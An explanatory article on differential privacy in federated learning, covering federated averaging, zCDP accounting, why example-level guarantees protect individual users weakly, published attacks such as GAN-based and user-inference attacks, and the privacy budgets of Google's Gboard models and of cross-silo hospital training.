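# User-level privacy in federated learning and its cost in accuracy

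## What do federated learning and differential privacy each protect?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends them the current model, each of them trains it a little on their own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind smartphone tasks such as predicting the next word a person will type. The training data for that task is everything people type on their phones, including passwords, which is a good reason not to copy it to a data centre.

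Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition that limits how much the distribution of a computation's output can change when one unit of the input data changes. Algorithms usually meet it by adding random noise. Federated learning reduces what the server collects, while DP restricts what anyone can work out about a person from the computation's output, including the parameters of a trained model. Google applies both to the language models behind its Gboard phone keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) also lists production systems for federated learning at Apple and Meta.

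### One round of federated averaging

The best-known training algorithm is federated averaging. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the available participants, called clients. A phone typically counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each chosen client downloads the current model and runs gradient descent on its own examples, changing the model's parameters in small steps that reduce its errors, often with several passes over the data. It then sends back its new parameters or, equivalently, the difference between the new and old ones, called the update. The server averages what it receives to produce the starting model for the next round.

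The original version weights the average by the amount of data:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters that client k sends back, n_k is the number of examples it holds, and n is the total number of examples. A phone with 3,000 examples therefore has ten times the weight of a phone with 300.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones. In federated averaging, every client starts the round from the same model. Clients then make local passes over their own data to save communication, since phones have slow connections and reasonably fast processors. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than taking one synchronised gradient step per round.

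The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gives typical sizes for such systems, which it calls cross-device. They have a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The server cannot address individual devices, and it must allow for 5% or more of them dropping out during a round. A given device will probably take part only once while a model is trained.

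In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always online and can take part in every round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) mentions hospitals that train on their medical records and banks that train fraud detectors together. Protecting "a client" means different things in the two settings because a phone mostly holds one person's data, while a hospital holds thousands of people's.

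### What keeping the data local leaves exposed

The privacy case for federated learning is based on data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more than a task requires. An update cannot contain more information about a person than the raw data it came from, and it usually contains much less. The server can also delete each update once it has computed the average.

An update can still reveal a lot about a person's data, even if it contains much less information than the data itself. McMahan and colleagues gave an example in a footnote. If a model treats text as an unordered collection of words and the client sends the gradient over all its data, the gradient is non-zero for exactly the words the person has typed. Kairouz and colleagues accordingly wrote that plain federated learning comes with "no formal guarantee of privacy".

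Attacks have since gone well beyond word lists. In gradient inversion, an attacker who sees a client's update tries to recover the training examples behind it. *Belt and Braces*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes one version that starts from dummy examples and adjusts them until they would produce nearly the same gradient. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches of examples, to leakage that builds up over several rounds, and to language models.

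It is less clear how far this threatens real systems. In its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Union (2025) judged that reconstruction is complicated and would succeed for only a fraction of the training data. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents a stronger attack, acknowledges that it is "poorly understood" when such attacks are a realistic threat, since most of the leading ones recover data only approximately and without guaranteed success. Newer evidence shows a more effective attack. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of image batches of up to 128 pictures from a single round by passively observing an honestly trained network. Their result applies to clients that send one plain gradient. Data is harder to recover under federated averaging, which usually combines many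 steps into an update, and harder still from a sum over many clients. Still, it would be unwise to base a privacy claim on the difficulty of the attack.

Hiding the updates by encrypting them during training would not be enough either, because the finished model goes out to users. An attacker who can query a model can sometimes tell whether a particular example was in its training data (membership inference) or extract pieces of that data.

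For these reasons the European Union warned against assuming that either the exchanged data or the resulting model is anonymous without checking each case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on the EU's data protection law. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation version from July, set out three tests: whether anyone could, by means they are reasonably likely to use, isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. The tests do not include where the raw data is stored. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

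Daly and colleagues make the same distinction in engineering terms. Minimisation limits who sees what while the system runs, and anonymisation limits how much the released output depends on whether any particular user's data was included. By their account, the federated systems of 2017–2020 offered minimisation but "no formal anonymization".

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy turns "should not vary much" into an inequality. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

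P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one unit of data. The differential privacy inequality does not specify the unit, which could be a single training example or, as Kairouz and colleagues define it for federated learning, all the records of one user.

When δ = 0, ε caps the factor by which one unit of data can raise or lower the probability of any outcome. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 1, an observer who starts out giving D and D′ a 50% chance each can reach at most 73% confidence in either, whatever else the observer knows.

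The δ allows for rare exceptions. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under D and its probability under D′, and δ is roughly the chance that this loss exceeds ε. An algorithm that picked one of n people at random and published that person's full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so engineers set δ far below 1/n.

Differential privacy does not hide patterns that hold for people in general. A keyboard model can still learn that "happy" often comes before "birthday", because it would have learned this without any one person's messages.

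### A worked example: the noisy average

Suppose 1,000 people each report how many hours a day they spend on their phones, and a researcher wants to publish the average. Before averaging, the researcher lowers any answer above 10 hours to 10. Two datasets are adjacent here if they differ in one of the 1,000 answers.

One answer can move the average by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01 hours. The sensitivity, Δ, is this largest change in the exact result between any two adjacent datasets. Without the cut-off, a person who typed 5,000 by mistake would move the average by five hours, too much for a modest amount of noise to hide. The cut-off also makes the average a little low, because someone who spends 14 hours counts as 10.

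The researcher then adds a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.05 hours, or three minutes. This is five times the sensitivity, and that ratio determines the strength of the guarantee. A smaller group needs more noise for the same protection. With 100 people, the sensitivity is 0.1 hours, so the standard deviation has to be half an hour, compared with 18 seconds for 10,000 people.

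Once the noisy average is published, anyone can round it, convert it to minutes or use it in another calculation without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the original answers again. This property is called post-processing. In federated learning, it means that if the noisy sum of updates in each round is private, the model the server builds from those sums is private too, and so are its predictions.

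If the researcher repeats the survey every day with the same people, each release leaks a little more about them, and the privacy losses add up. The rules for adding these losses are known as composition, and federated training depends on them heavily because it runs for thousands of rounds.

### Adding up the loss with zCDP

Composition is awkward to calculate in terms of ε and δ. Simply adding the ε values exaggerates the loss, and the sharper standard theorems are still not tight for plain Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a definition that suits Gaussian noise exactly, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all adjacent D and D′ and every α > 1,

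D_α(A(D) ‖ A(D′)) ≤ ρα,

where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In effect the condition makes the privacy loss behave like a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so that large losses are very unlikely. Smaller ρ means more privacy.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a number with sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). For the phone survey, that is 0.01² / (2 × 0.05²) = 0.02. The values of ρ add under composition, so 25 daily surveys with fresh noise have a total ρ of 25 × 0.02 = 0.5.

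To get back to the more familiar pair of numbers, Bun and Steinke bound the chance that the loss exceeds ρ + λ by e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for λ gives the standard conversion:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶, one survey has ε ≈ 1.07 and 25 surveys have ε ≈ 5.8, whereas adding up the 25 values of ε would give about 27. While ρ is small, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. This is a large part of why private training over many rounds is feasible.

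Adding releases still requires much more noise in each one. If the same people are in all of them, keeping the total at ρ = 0.5 requires noise of five times the sensitivity in each of 25 releases, but about 32 times in each of 1,000.

The formula also gives a slightly larger ε than necessary. For more than thirty Gboard language models, Daly and colleagues report ρ between 0.0144 and 1.86, and ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the same lowest and highest ρ, the formula would give ε of about 1.17 and 14.9. The reported values are lower because they come from tighter conversions.

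### Who adds the noise

So far the researcher has seen everyone's true answer, as in central DP, where a trusted server collects the exact contributions and adds the noise itself. In local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect its own contribution before sending it. In distributed DP, each client adds a small share of the noise, and cryptography or protected hardware ensures that the server sees only the total.

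In the survey example, local DP gives a much larger error than central or distributed DP. Under local DP a single answer can change by 10 hours, so for the same ρ = 0.02 each person needs noise with a standard deviation of 50 hours. Averaging over 1,000 people reduces the error to about 95 minutes, compared with three minutes under central DP. Under distributed DP each person adds noise of about 1.6 hours, and the error is again three minutes if everyone takes part and only the sum is visible. The survey collects one number per person, while a model update has thousands or millions of coordinates, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls local DP for whole users on their own devices "currently not practical".

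### What the 2021 survey left open

Researchers developed most of the theory behind these tools for single records. Kairouz and colleagues wrote that, for many standard estimation and learning tasks, researchers understood the tradeoff between accuracy and privacy well when the unit of privacy was one record, but much less well when it was a whole user, especially if some users contributed far more data than others. They cited recent progress on user-level privacy for one basic problem, learning a discrete distribution. In practice, they expected a large loss of accuracy at moderate privacy budgets unless the dataset was big enough.

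Unequal contributions are also a practical problem. Model updates have no natural maximum size, so the server has to set a limit and scale down any update that exceeds it. A low limit distorts what heavy users contribute, while a high limit raises the sensitivity and therefore the noise for everybody. The survey left open how to choose these limits adaptively when one phone may hold far more examples than another.

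The tightest privacy accounting methods that the survey discusses work best when the server draws a uniformly random sample of users for each round, because an observer then can't be sure who took part. A server that has to wait for phones to be idle and charging cannot draw such a sample. The full population is also unknown in advance, and phones drop out midway. Kairouz and colleagues wanted a protocol that works under these conditions, lets each device decide when to join, and allows the server to compute a tight (ε, δ) from what it can observe. Recent work suggested that this was possible, but nobody had built it end to end for a production system.

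The last gap is that central DP does not protect against a server that keeps the raw updates or skips the noise. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of many clients' updates, helps with this. But the versions in the survey still let the server see that sum in every round, and they relied on the server to behave honestly while the clients set up their keys. A malicious operator could also fill a round with fake devices and one real one, then subtract the fake devices' known updates from the sum to recover the real person's update. Three years after the survey's final version, Daly and colleagues reported that users and outside auditors of federated systems still had little means of verifying what the server does.

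## Why is it not enough to protect one training example at a time?

The designer of a differentially private system must choose the unit of data it protects. Most early work on private machine learning chose a single training example. That is reasonable for a survey in which everyone answers once, but it protects people much less when each of them supplies thousands of similar examples, as phone users do.

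### Two kinds of adjacent datasets

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) distinguished two meanings of "adjacent" in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. Two datasets are example-adjacent if adding or removing a single training example turns one into the other, and user-adjacent if adding or removing all of a single user's examples does. Example-level DP requires the inequality with ε and δ to hold for every example-adjacent pair of datasets, and user-level DP requires the same inequality for every user-adjacent pair.

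Suppose the training data for a phone keyboard contains 1,000 words from each of a million people. Example-level DP keeps the trained model much the same as if any one of the billion words had been left out, while user-level DP does this for all 1,000 words from any one person.

McMahan and colleagues use the keyboard as their running example. Their network learns to predict the next word. Each typed word adds its own term to the error that training reduces, so each word counts as an example, and one person may contribute many thousands. Someone might also send the same door code to six different visitors over a year. Example-level DP hides whether any one of those six messages was in the data, but the model can still learn the code from the other five. User-level DP limits how much the model can differ from one trained without any of the six.

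According to *It's My Data Too* (2025), which applies the same idea to email, a company using this kind of protection can promise people that a private fact about them is safe even if it appeared in every email they ever sent or received.

### Converting an example-level guarantee into a user-level one

Example-level DP gives a whole user some protection, through a property called group privacy. Removing a user's examples one at a time produces a series of datasets, each of which differs from the next by one example, so the guarantee applies at each step.

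Let D₀ be the full dataset and D_k the dataset without the user's k examples. The first link gives

P(A(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D₁) ∈ S) + δ.

Applying the same bound to the probability on the right gives

P(A(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^(2ε) · P(A(D₂) ∈ S) + δ(1 + e^ε).

After k links the multiplier is e^(kε), and the δ terms add up to a geometric series:

δ_user = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

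If each example has a privacy guarantee of (ε, δ), a user with k examples has a user-level ε of kε, and δ grows by more than a factor of k. For a user with 1,000 examples, a user-level ε of 1 requires an example-level ε of 0.001. The multiplier on δ is (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 1,700, so a user-level δ of 10⁻¹⁰ requires an example-level δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Some papers, including *FriendlyCore* (2021), use a simpler and looser multiplier, k · e^(kε), which gives about 2,700 here.

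An example-level ε of 1 protects a user with many examples much less than it seems to. A user with ten examples has a user-level ε of 10 and a δ about 12,800 times larger. For a user with 1,000 examples, ε is 1,000 and the group privacy formula gives a δ far above 1, so there is no guarantee.

The calculation is simpler in zCDP, the accounting method based on the single parameter ρ. Bun and Steinke proved that ρ becomes k²ρ for a group of k records. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ρ is Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most that one record can move the result. A group of k records can move it by up to kΔ, which multiplies ρ by k².

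In the phone survey described earlier, one answer out of 1,000 had ρ = 0.02, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.07 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If one person had supplied ten of the answers, that person's ρ would be 100 × 0.02 = 2, and ε would be about 12.5. To restore ρ = 0.02, the researcher would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise from three minutes to 30 minutes.

For a user with 1,000 examples, ρ grows by a factor of a million. This is about equivalent to the 1,000-fold growth in ε, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ while ρ is small. A user-level ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.0175. Each example would need ρ ≈ 1.75 × 10⁻⁸, or ε ≈ 0.00098 at the same δ. By either measure, protecting the user takes about 1,000 times as much noise as protecting a single example to the same level.

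Better mathematics can't remove this factor in general, because the Gaussian mechanism reaches k²ρ, as Bun and Steinke pointed out. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy through the error rates of an attacker who tries to tell two datasets apart, and proves that its group bound can't be improved in general either. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that converting ρ into the Gaussian measure before accounting for the group gives a slightly tighter figure than converting afterwards.

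DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for example-level DP, takes a random batch of examples at each step, limits the length of each example's gradient, and adds noise to the sum. One user's examples will rarely all land in the same batch, so an analysis of DP-SGD that accounts for this gives a better result than the chain argument. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) first used the simple group bound and later replaced it with a tighter one of this kind.

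In 2017, McMahan and colleagues judged that the simple conversion would have a "prohibitive privacy cost" for keyboards. They instead changed federated averaging so that it limits and masks each user's whole update.

### Heavy contributors and correlated records

Example-level DP gives the weakest protection to the people who contribute the most examples, because a person's ε grows with the number of examples they contribute. Chua and colleagues report that in their training set of about 240,000 Enron Corporation emails, the median sender wrote two and the most prolific wrote 5,049. With an example-level ε of 0.1, the basic group bound gives the median sender a user-level ε of 0.2 and the most prolific sender one of about 505. Lowering the most prolific sender's ε to 1 would require an example-level ε of about 0.0002, and the extra noise would spoil what the model learns from everyone else.

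The group bound describes the worst case, in which all of a user's examples push the result in the same direction. Suppose the noise in a sum is five times the largest effect of one example, and a user has 1,000 examples that each have this effect. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined effect is typically about √1,000 ≈ 32 times that of one example, or six times the noise. If they all push the same way, the combined effect is 200 times the noise. Real users are somewhere in between, because they mention the same friends, make the same spelling mistakes and sign off the same way across many examples. The effects of these shared features add up, while the noise stays the same.

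In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a specialised hospital whose patient records resemble one another. Noise that masks each record does not fully mask the correlations between them, so an attacker could still recover what is characteristic of the hospital as a whole. They give this as a reason to prefer user-level DP but don't test it experimentally.

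None of this violates the example-level guarantee, which only compares the results of training with and without one record. A trait that also appears in the user's other 999 records is in the training data in both cases.

### Attacks that use a whole person's data

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes the best-known early attack. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that judges them. The attacker joins the training as an ordinary participant and uses the shared model as the discriminator. The attacker adjusts a generator until the shared model classifies the generated images under a label that only the victim has, then trains on these images under a made-up label and uploads the resulting update. For the shared model to tell the two labels apart, the victim's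 updates have to carry finer details of the real images, which improves the attacker's next round of fakes.

In one test, 40 honest participants each held photographs of a different person's face, and a 41st participant, the attacker, had no data. The attacker obtained recognisable images of a victim's face even when the participants used record-level DP. But the privacy budgets were very loose. In the two-party experiments, ε was 10 or 100 for every shared parameter, and Hitaj and colleagues called the effect of DP at such levels questionable. When they lowered ε to 0.01 per parameter, the attack failed because the model no longer learned anything.

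So the experiment provides little evidence about example-level DP at a serious privacy budget. The conceptual point is stronger, because the generated face was not a copy of any training photograph, and a guarantee about single photographs does not rule out such a face. Hitaj and colleagues thought that DP at the level of a user or device would stop the attack, though they did not know how to build such a system. It would also have stopped the model from learning the task they used, since a model with a strong user-level guarantee can't learn to recognise a face that appears in only one participant's data.

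In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) doubted that this attack carries over to federated averaging, because the server averages the attacker's update with everyone else's and so dilutes its influence. The attack did not converge in their comparison with 20 clients. They instead made the server the attacker and let it see each client's update separately. The server first reconstructs artificial images from each client's update by gradient inversion. It uses these images to train a discriminator to tell real images from fake ones, recognise what an image shows, and tell the victim's data from other clients' data. A generator trained against this discriminator then produces images in the victim's particular style.

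Wang and colleagues tested this with ten clients. When they rotated the victim's handwritten digits, the attack produced rotated digits. When the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses, it produced faces with glasses, although other clients had photographs of the same people without them. They also scored the images with a common automatic measure. Real photographs scored 1.55, the attack's images 1.42 and those from the earlier GAN attack 1.18. A more intrusive version of the attack, in which the server trains a separate copy of the model with the victim alone, scored 1.61. That is higher than real photographs scored, so the measure can't be a good guide to how closely the images match the victim's data.

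The attack recovered traits that ran through all of the victim's data, which example-level DP does not protect. However, Wang and colleagues only argued that DP would not prevent the attack and did not test it with noise. Their server could also read each client's individual update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

Better evidence about example-level DP comes from language models. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, asked whether an attacker could tell that a person's writing had been used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on new text. The attacker has a few texts by that person, but they don't have to be the ones used in training. For each text x, the attacker compares its probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under a reference model that has not seen the person's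 data, and then takes the average over m texts:

T = (1/m) · Σ log( p_tuned(x) / p_ref(x) ).

A high value suggests that the person took part. The attack works because the model adapts to how its training users write in general. During fine-tuning, the model kept getting better at predicting unseen texts by people in the training set and worse at predicting texts by other people.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on three collections of text. They measured the attack's success by the chance that it scores a random participant higher than a random non-participant, which is 50% for guessing. The attack reached 88% for Enron emails, 66% for news articles grouped by website, and 56% for Reddit comments. With only a single email, it still reached 73%. These differences fit their theoretical analysis, in which users are easier to detect if they supply a larger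 share of the data or write more distinctively. The Enron collection in this experiment had only 136 senders, compared with over 5,000 Reddit users.

Small habits can also expose a person. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same ten-token phrase, a few words long, into all of each real Reddit user's comments, the attack's success rose from 56% to 65%. An email signature could have a similar effect.

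They then fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails with example-level DP at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The attack's success fell from 88.1% to 64.7%. At a threshold where the attacker wrongly accuses 5% of non-participants, the share of participants caught fell from 27.9% to 11.8%. At a stricter threshold, where the attacker wrongly accuses 1%, the share caught rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. That rise is weak evidence of a real increase, since the percentages match three and six senders out of 68. The model also became clearly worse, as its prediction error on unseen text rose from 2.43 to 2.77.

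This is a better outcome than group privacy guarantees. The median sender in the collection had 279 emails, so an example-level ε of 2 becomes a user-level ε in the hundreds, which is worthless as a guarantee. Yet the attack became much weaker, perhaps partly because the noisy model learned less about everything. The failure of one attack also doesn't show that others would fail. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a stronger attack on single records in fine-tuned models and warns that tests with weaker attacks may greatly underestimate how much a model leaks.

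Limiting each user's data worked well in one test by Kandpal and colleagues. For artificial users with a repeated phrase in the news collection, the attack's success dropped from 77% with 100 documents per user to almost chance with five. The researchers noted that this limit is practical only when there are many users and plenty of data.

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) study people whose details are scattered across many texts. They start with a name and a few clues and question a language model using techniques from investigative interviews. They compare the meaning of its answers and train a classifier to decide whether the training data contained information about that person. On the same 50-to-100 scale, they reached up to 97% for people, using only the text that the model generated, and did less well for organisations. They did not test models trained with DP or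 federated learning, but their results suggest that a model can learn about a person from many short mentions, even if it can't reproduce any one of the texts. Those mentions may also come from texts that other people wrote, which a guarantee for each contributor's own data would not cover.

### When protecting single examples is enough

Some researchers think the danger from such attacks is overstated. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, cites a review that checked membership inference attacks on classifiers against four requirements. The model should not be overfitted and should be accurate enough to be worth attacking, and the attack should be reliable and require a reasonable amount of computation. None of the attacks met all four. The review did not cover generative language models like those Kandpal and colleagues attacked, but their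 weak result for Reddit also suggests that the danger is overstated for large groups of users.

How much an attacker gains by learning that someone took part also matters. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out that membership is itself sensitive if the data comes from, say, an addiction treatment programme. If the training data is only a sample of the population, though, people can often plausibly deny what an attacker infers about them. Learning that someone's phone helped train a keyboard with hundreds of millions of users reveals next to nothing about them. But the text they typed can still contain secrets, such as a door code they entered repeatedly, however many people use the keyboard.

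Example-level DP also needs less noise, so it reduces accuracy less. Suppose 1,000 people each supply 1,000 numbers, and we want the average of all million. Without any assumptions about how similar a person's numbers are, hiding one person's whole contribution takes 1,000 times as much noise as hiding one number. Random sampling widens the gap. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that when each user trains on a random part of their own data, each record is less likely to be used, which strengthens the record-level guarantee without extra noise. This doesn't help hide the user, who contributes an update either way.

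If each person supplies exactly one record, example-level and user-level privacy are the same, so any example-level algorithm is enough. This holds for the patients of a hospital that contributes one X-ray per patient. When people have a few records each, *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests keeping at most b records per person and running an example-level algorithm with ε/b and δ/b. By the group formula above, the resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than intended. At a user-level ε of 1, δ is about 1.3 times the intended value with two records per person, and about 1.6 times with five.

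Example-level DP may also be enough when the only worry is that someone could extract a particular fact. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) calls it well known that even weak DP limits the reconstruction of training data. Suppose one training example contains a random 12-digit account number. A blind guess would be right with probability one in a trillion. With example-level ε = 10, access to the model can raise that probability at most 22,000-fold, to about one in 45 million, plus δ. But if the same number appears in five of the user's examples, the factor becomes e⁵⁰, which is more than a trillion, so the bound no longer limits the chance of a correct guess.

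*Hush!* deals with this by protecting each secret as a unit, much as user-level DP protects each user, and it allows stronger protection for some secrets than for others. The trainer has to know which examples contain which secret. This is feasible for a company's own documents but much harder for text on people's phones, which federated learning is supposed to keep the trainer from reading.

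## What counts as one user, and what counts as all of their data?

User-level DP requires a rule for which data belongs to which user. Records usually refer to phones, accounts or organisations rather than people, so two systems with the same user-level ε can protect quite different things.

### Devices, accounts and people

Gboard treats each device as a user. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report on more than twenty language models that Google trained this way. The guarantee for each model compares normal training with training in which zeros replace every update from one device, however much text that device holds. This is user-level differential privacy for someone who types on a single phone that nobody else uses. The guarantee is stronger for a family sharing a tablet, because it hides all of their typing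 on it, and weaker for someone whose phone and tablet both take part in training.

A second participating device can multiply a person's ρ by up to four, by the group privacy property. Xu and colleagues report ρ = 0.35 for their next-word model for Spanish in Spain, which the standard formula converts to an ε of about 6.0 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a person with two devices, ρ could be as high as 1.4 and ε about 12.8.

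Protecting people rather than devices would require the server to link each person's devices. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that true person-level DP requires every example to carry a stable identifier for each real person connected with it, which real datasets essentially never have. Accounts do not reliably identify individuals either, since some people have several and others share one. In federated learning, an identifier linking someone's devices would also add to the personal data on the server, which data minimisation is meant to avoid.

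Some companies limit the unit in time as well. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), Facebook used ε = 2 for statistics on changes in its users' movements, and Apple used values from 2 to 16 for data from its phones and computers, both for one day of a user's data. Microsoft has described a budget of ε = 4 for everything a user contributes in six months. Gboard's first model with a formal guarantee had ε = 8.9 for all the data on a device. For a person who is in Facebook's data every day for a month, adding up the daily values gives a bound of 30 × 2 = 60, which is much weaker than Gboard's 8.9 even though Facebook's daily figure is lower.

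The guarantee also depends on how the second dataset differs from the first. Gboard's definition only removes the user's contribution, while replace-one adjacency replaces it with someone else's data. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε.

### Patients with records in several hospitals

In cross-silo learning, client-level DP hides whether a particular hospital took part. It also protects the hospital's patients, though their ε may be twice as large if the definition only covers removing the hospital. But the noise has to hide a whole hospital among at most a hundred or so. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that methods such as fine-tuning a large language model with DP typically need at least tens of thousands of privacy units. A company would struggle to find that many hospitals, though it may have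 that many users.

Earlier research on cross-silo learning mostly protected single records rather than all of a user's data. For example, each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own records and sends the model to the server. This is enough for patients with one record each. But if a patient has 20 records at one hospital and 12 at another, a user-level guarantee has to cover all 32, and neither hospital knows how many the other holds.

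Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated in *ULDP-FL* how much a record-level guarantee weakens when it has to cover many records. For a typical DP-SGD run, ε rose from 2.85 for one record to 2,100 for 32. Their conversion is loose, but even the roughly 300 given by Gaussian differential privacy is useless as a guarantee.

They therefore call two datasets adjacent if they differ in all the records of one person, whichever silos hold them. A simple way to meet this definition is to clip each hospital's update, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit C, and add noise to the sum. But one patient could affect every hospital's update. With five hospitals, the noise in the sum has to be five times as large as it would be if each patient could affect only one update, and it is averaged over only five updates.

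Their main method, ULDP-AVG, clips each patient's contribution separately. Each round has three steps:

1. Each hospital trains a separate copy of the current model for each of its patients, using only that patient's records.
2. It scales down any of these updates that are longer than C, then multiplies each one by a weight for that patient at that hospital.
3. It adds up the weighted updates, adds its share of the noise, and sends the result through secure aggregation.

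Each patient's weights add up to 1 across the hospitals. If w_s is the patient's weight at hospital s, the patient can therefore move the total over all hospitals by at most

Σ_s w_s · C = C,

no matter how many records they have.

The simplest choice is to give every hospital the same weight, but with 50 hospitals, a patient who has visited only one has at most a fiftieth of the influence that the limit allows. Kato and colleagues also tried weighting each hospital in proportion to the number of records the patient has there. A patient with 80 records at one hospital, 15 at a second and 5 at a third gets weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. In their tests on credit card data, these weights helped most when there were many silos and each person's records were concentrated in a few of them.

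Such weights would reveal where a person has been treated and how often. The researchers designed a cryptographic protocol that computes the weighted sum without disclosing the counts, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of model parameters. They leave models with millions of parameters to future work.

In tests on four datasets, ULDP-AVG was much more accurate than clipping by silo. It was competitive with methods that cap the number of records per person, and its ε was usually far smaller than theirs. On the credit card data, it learned more slowly than training without privacy and ended up less accurate. It did badly on handwritten digits when there were only 100 users with at most two kinds of digit each, because a model trained on one such user's data overfits to that user. When people have only one or two records each and the dataset is large, capping and group privacy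 may work better.

The researchers assigned the records to artificial users at random, so it is unclear how well the method would work for real patients. They also assumed that the silos had already matched their records under common user IDs. That matching would itself be a sensitive step for hospitals.

### Budgets across several models and over time

Each Gboard budget covers a single training run. Xu and colleagues state that they do not account for trial runs to tune the settings, or for testing several versions to choose the final one. Another model trained on the same phones has its own budget.

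The values of ρ for these separate runs add up. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google deployed the first next-word model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish model with ρ = 0.81, in February 2022. Xu and colleagues describe its successor and a second Spanish model, which re-ranks candidate words while a person types. The table shows the totals for a phone that took part in all three runs as often as the rules allowed. The last row is a hypothetical case in which Google retrains the two newer models every month for a year. The values of ε come from the standard formula and are slightly higher than the published ones.

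| Training runs | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| First next-word model | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| Second next-word model | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Re-ranking model | 0.89 | 9.9 |
| All three | 2.05 | 15.8 |
| Both newer models, 12 times each | 14.88 | 51.9 |

These are upper bounds, but a typical phone may not be far below them. The second next-word model took 1,900 rounds with at least 6,500 phones in each, from an estimated population of 4.2 million. The average phone therefore took part about three times, which was the maximum. Google would need about 3.5 times as much noise in each run to retrain 12 times for the same total ρ as a single run. Gboard's feature for longer suggestions adds nothing to the total because it reuses the next-word model without further training.

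*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) treats the privacy budget as a resource that a data centre allocates to competing projects, like processor time, except that budget cannot be reused once it is used up. In the paper's example, a company retrains an autocomplete model on its users' emails every day or week, and uses the same emails for spam detection, recommendations and advertising. The proposed system divides the data into blocks and retires each block once the projects have used up its budget.

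If a block holds one day of data, every new day brings a new budget, and the company can keep training indefinitely. But if the budget covers everything a user contributes, new data from the same user adds no budget. Luo and colleagues therefore describe user-level DP as hard to sustain when new models have to keep learning from the same people. A separate budget for each user and day avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee, because it covers each day of a user's data separately rather than all of it together.

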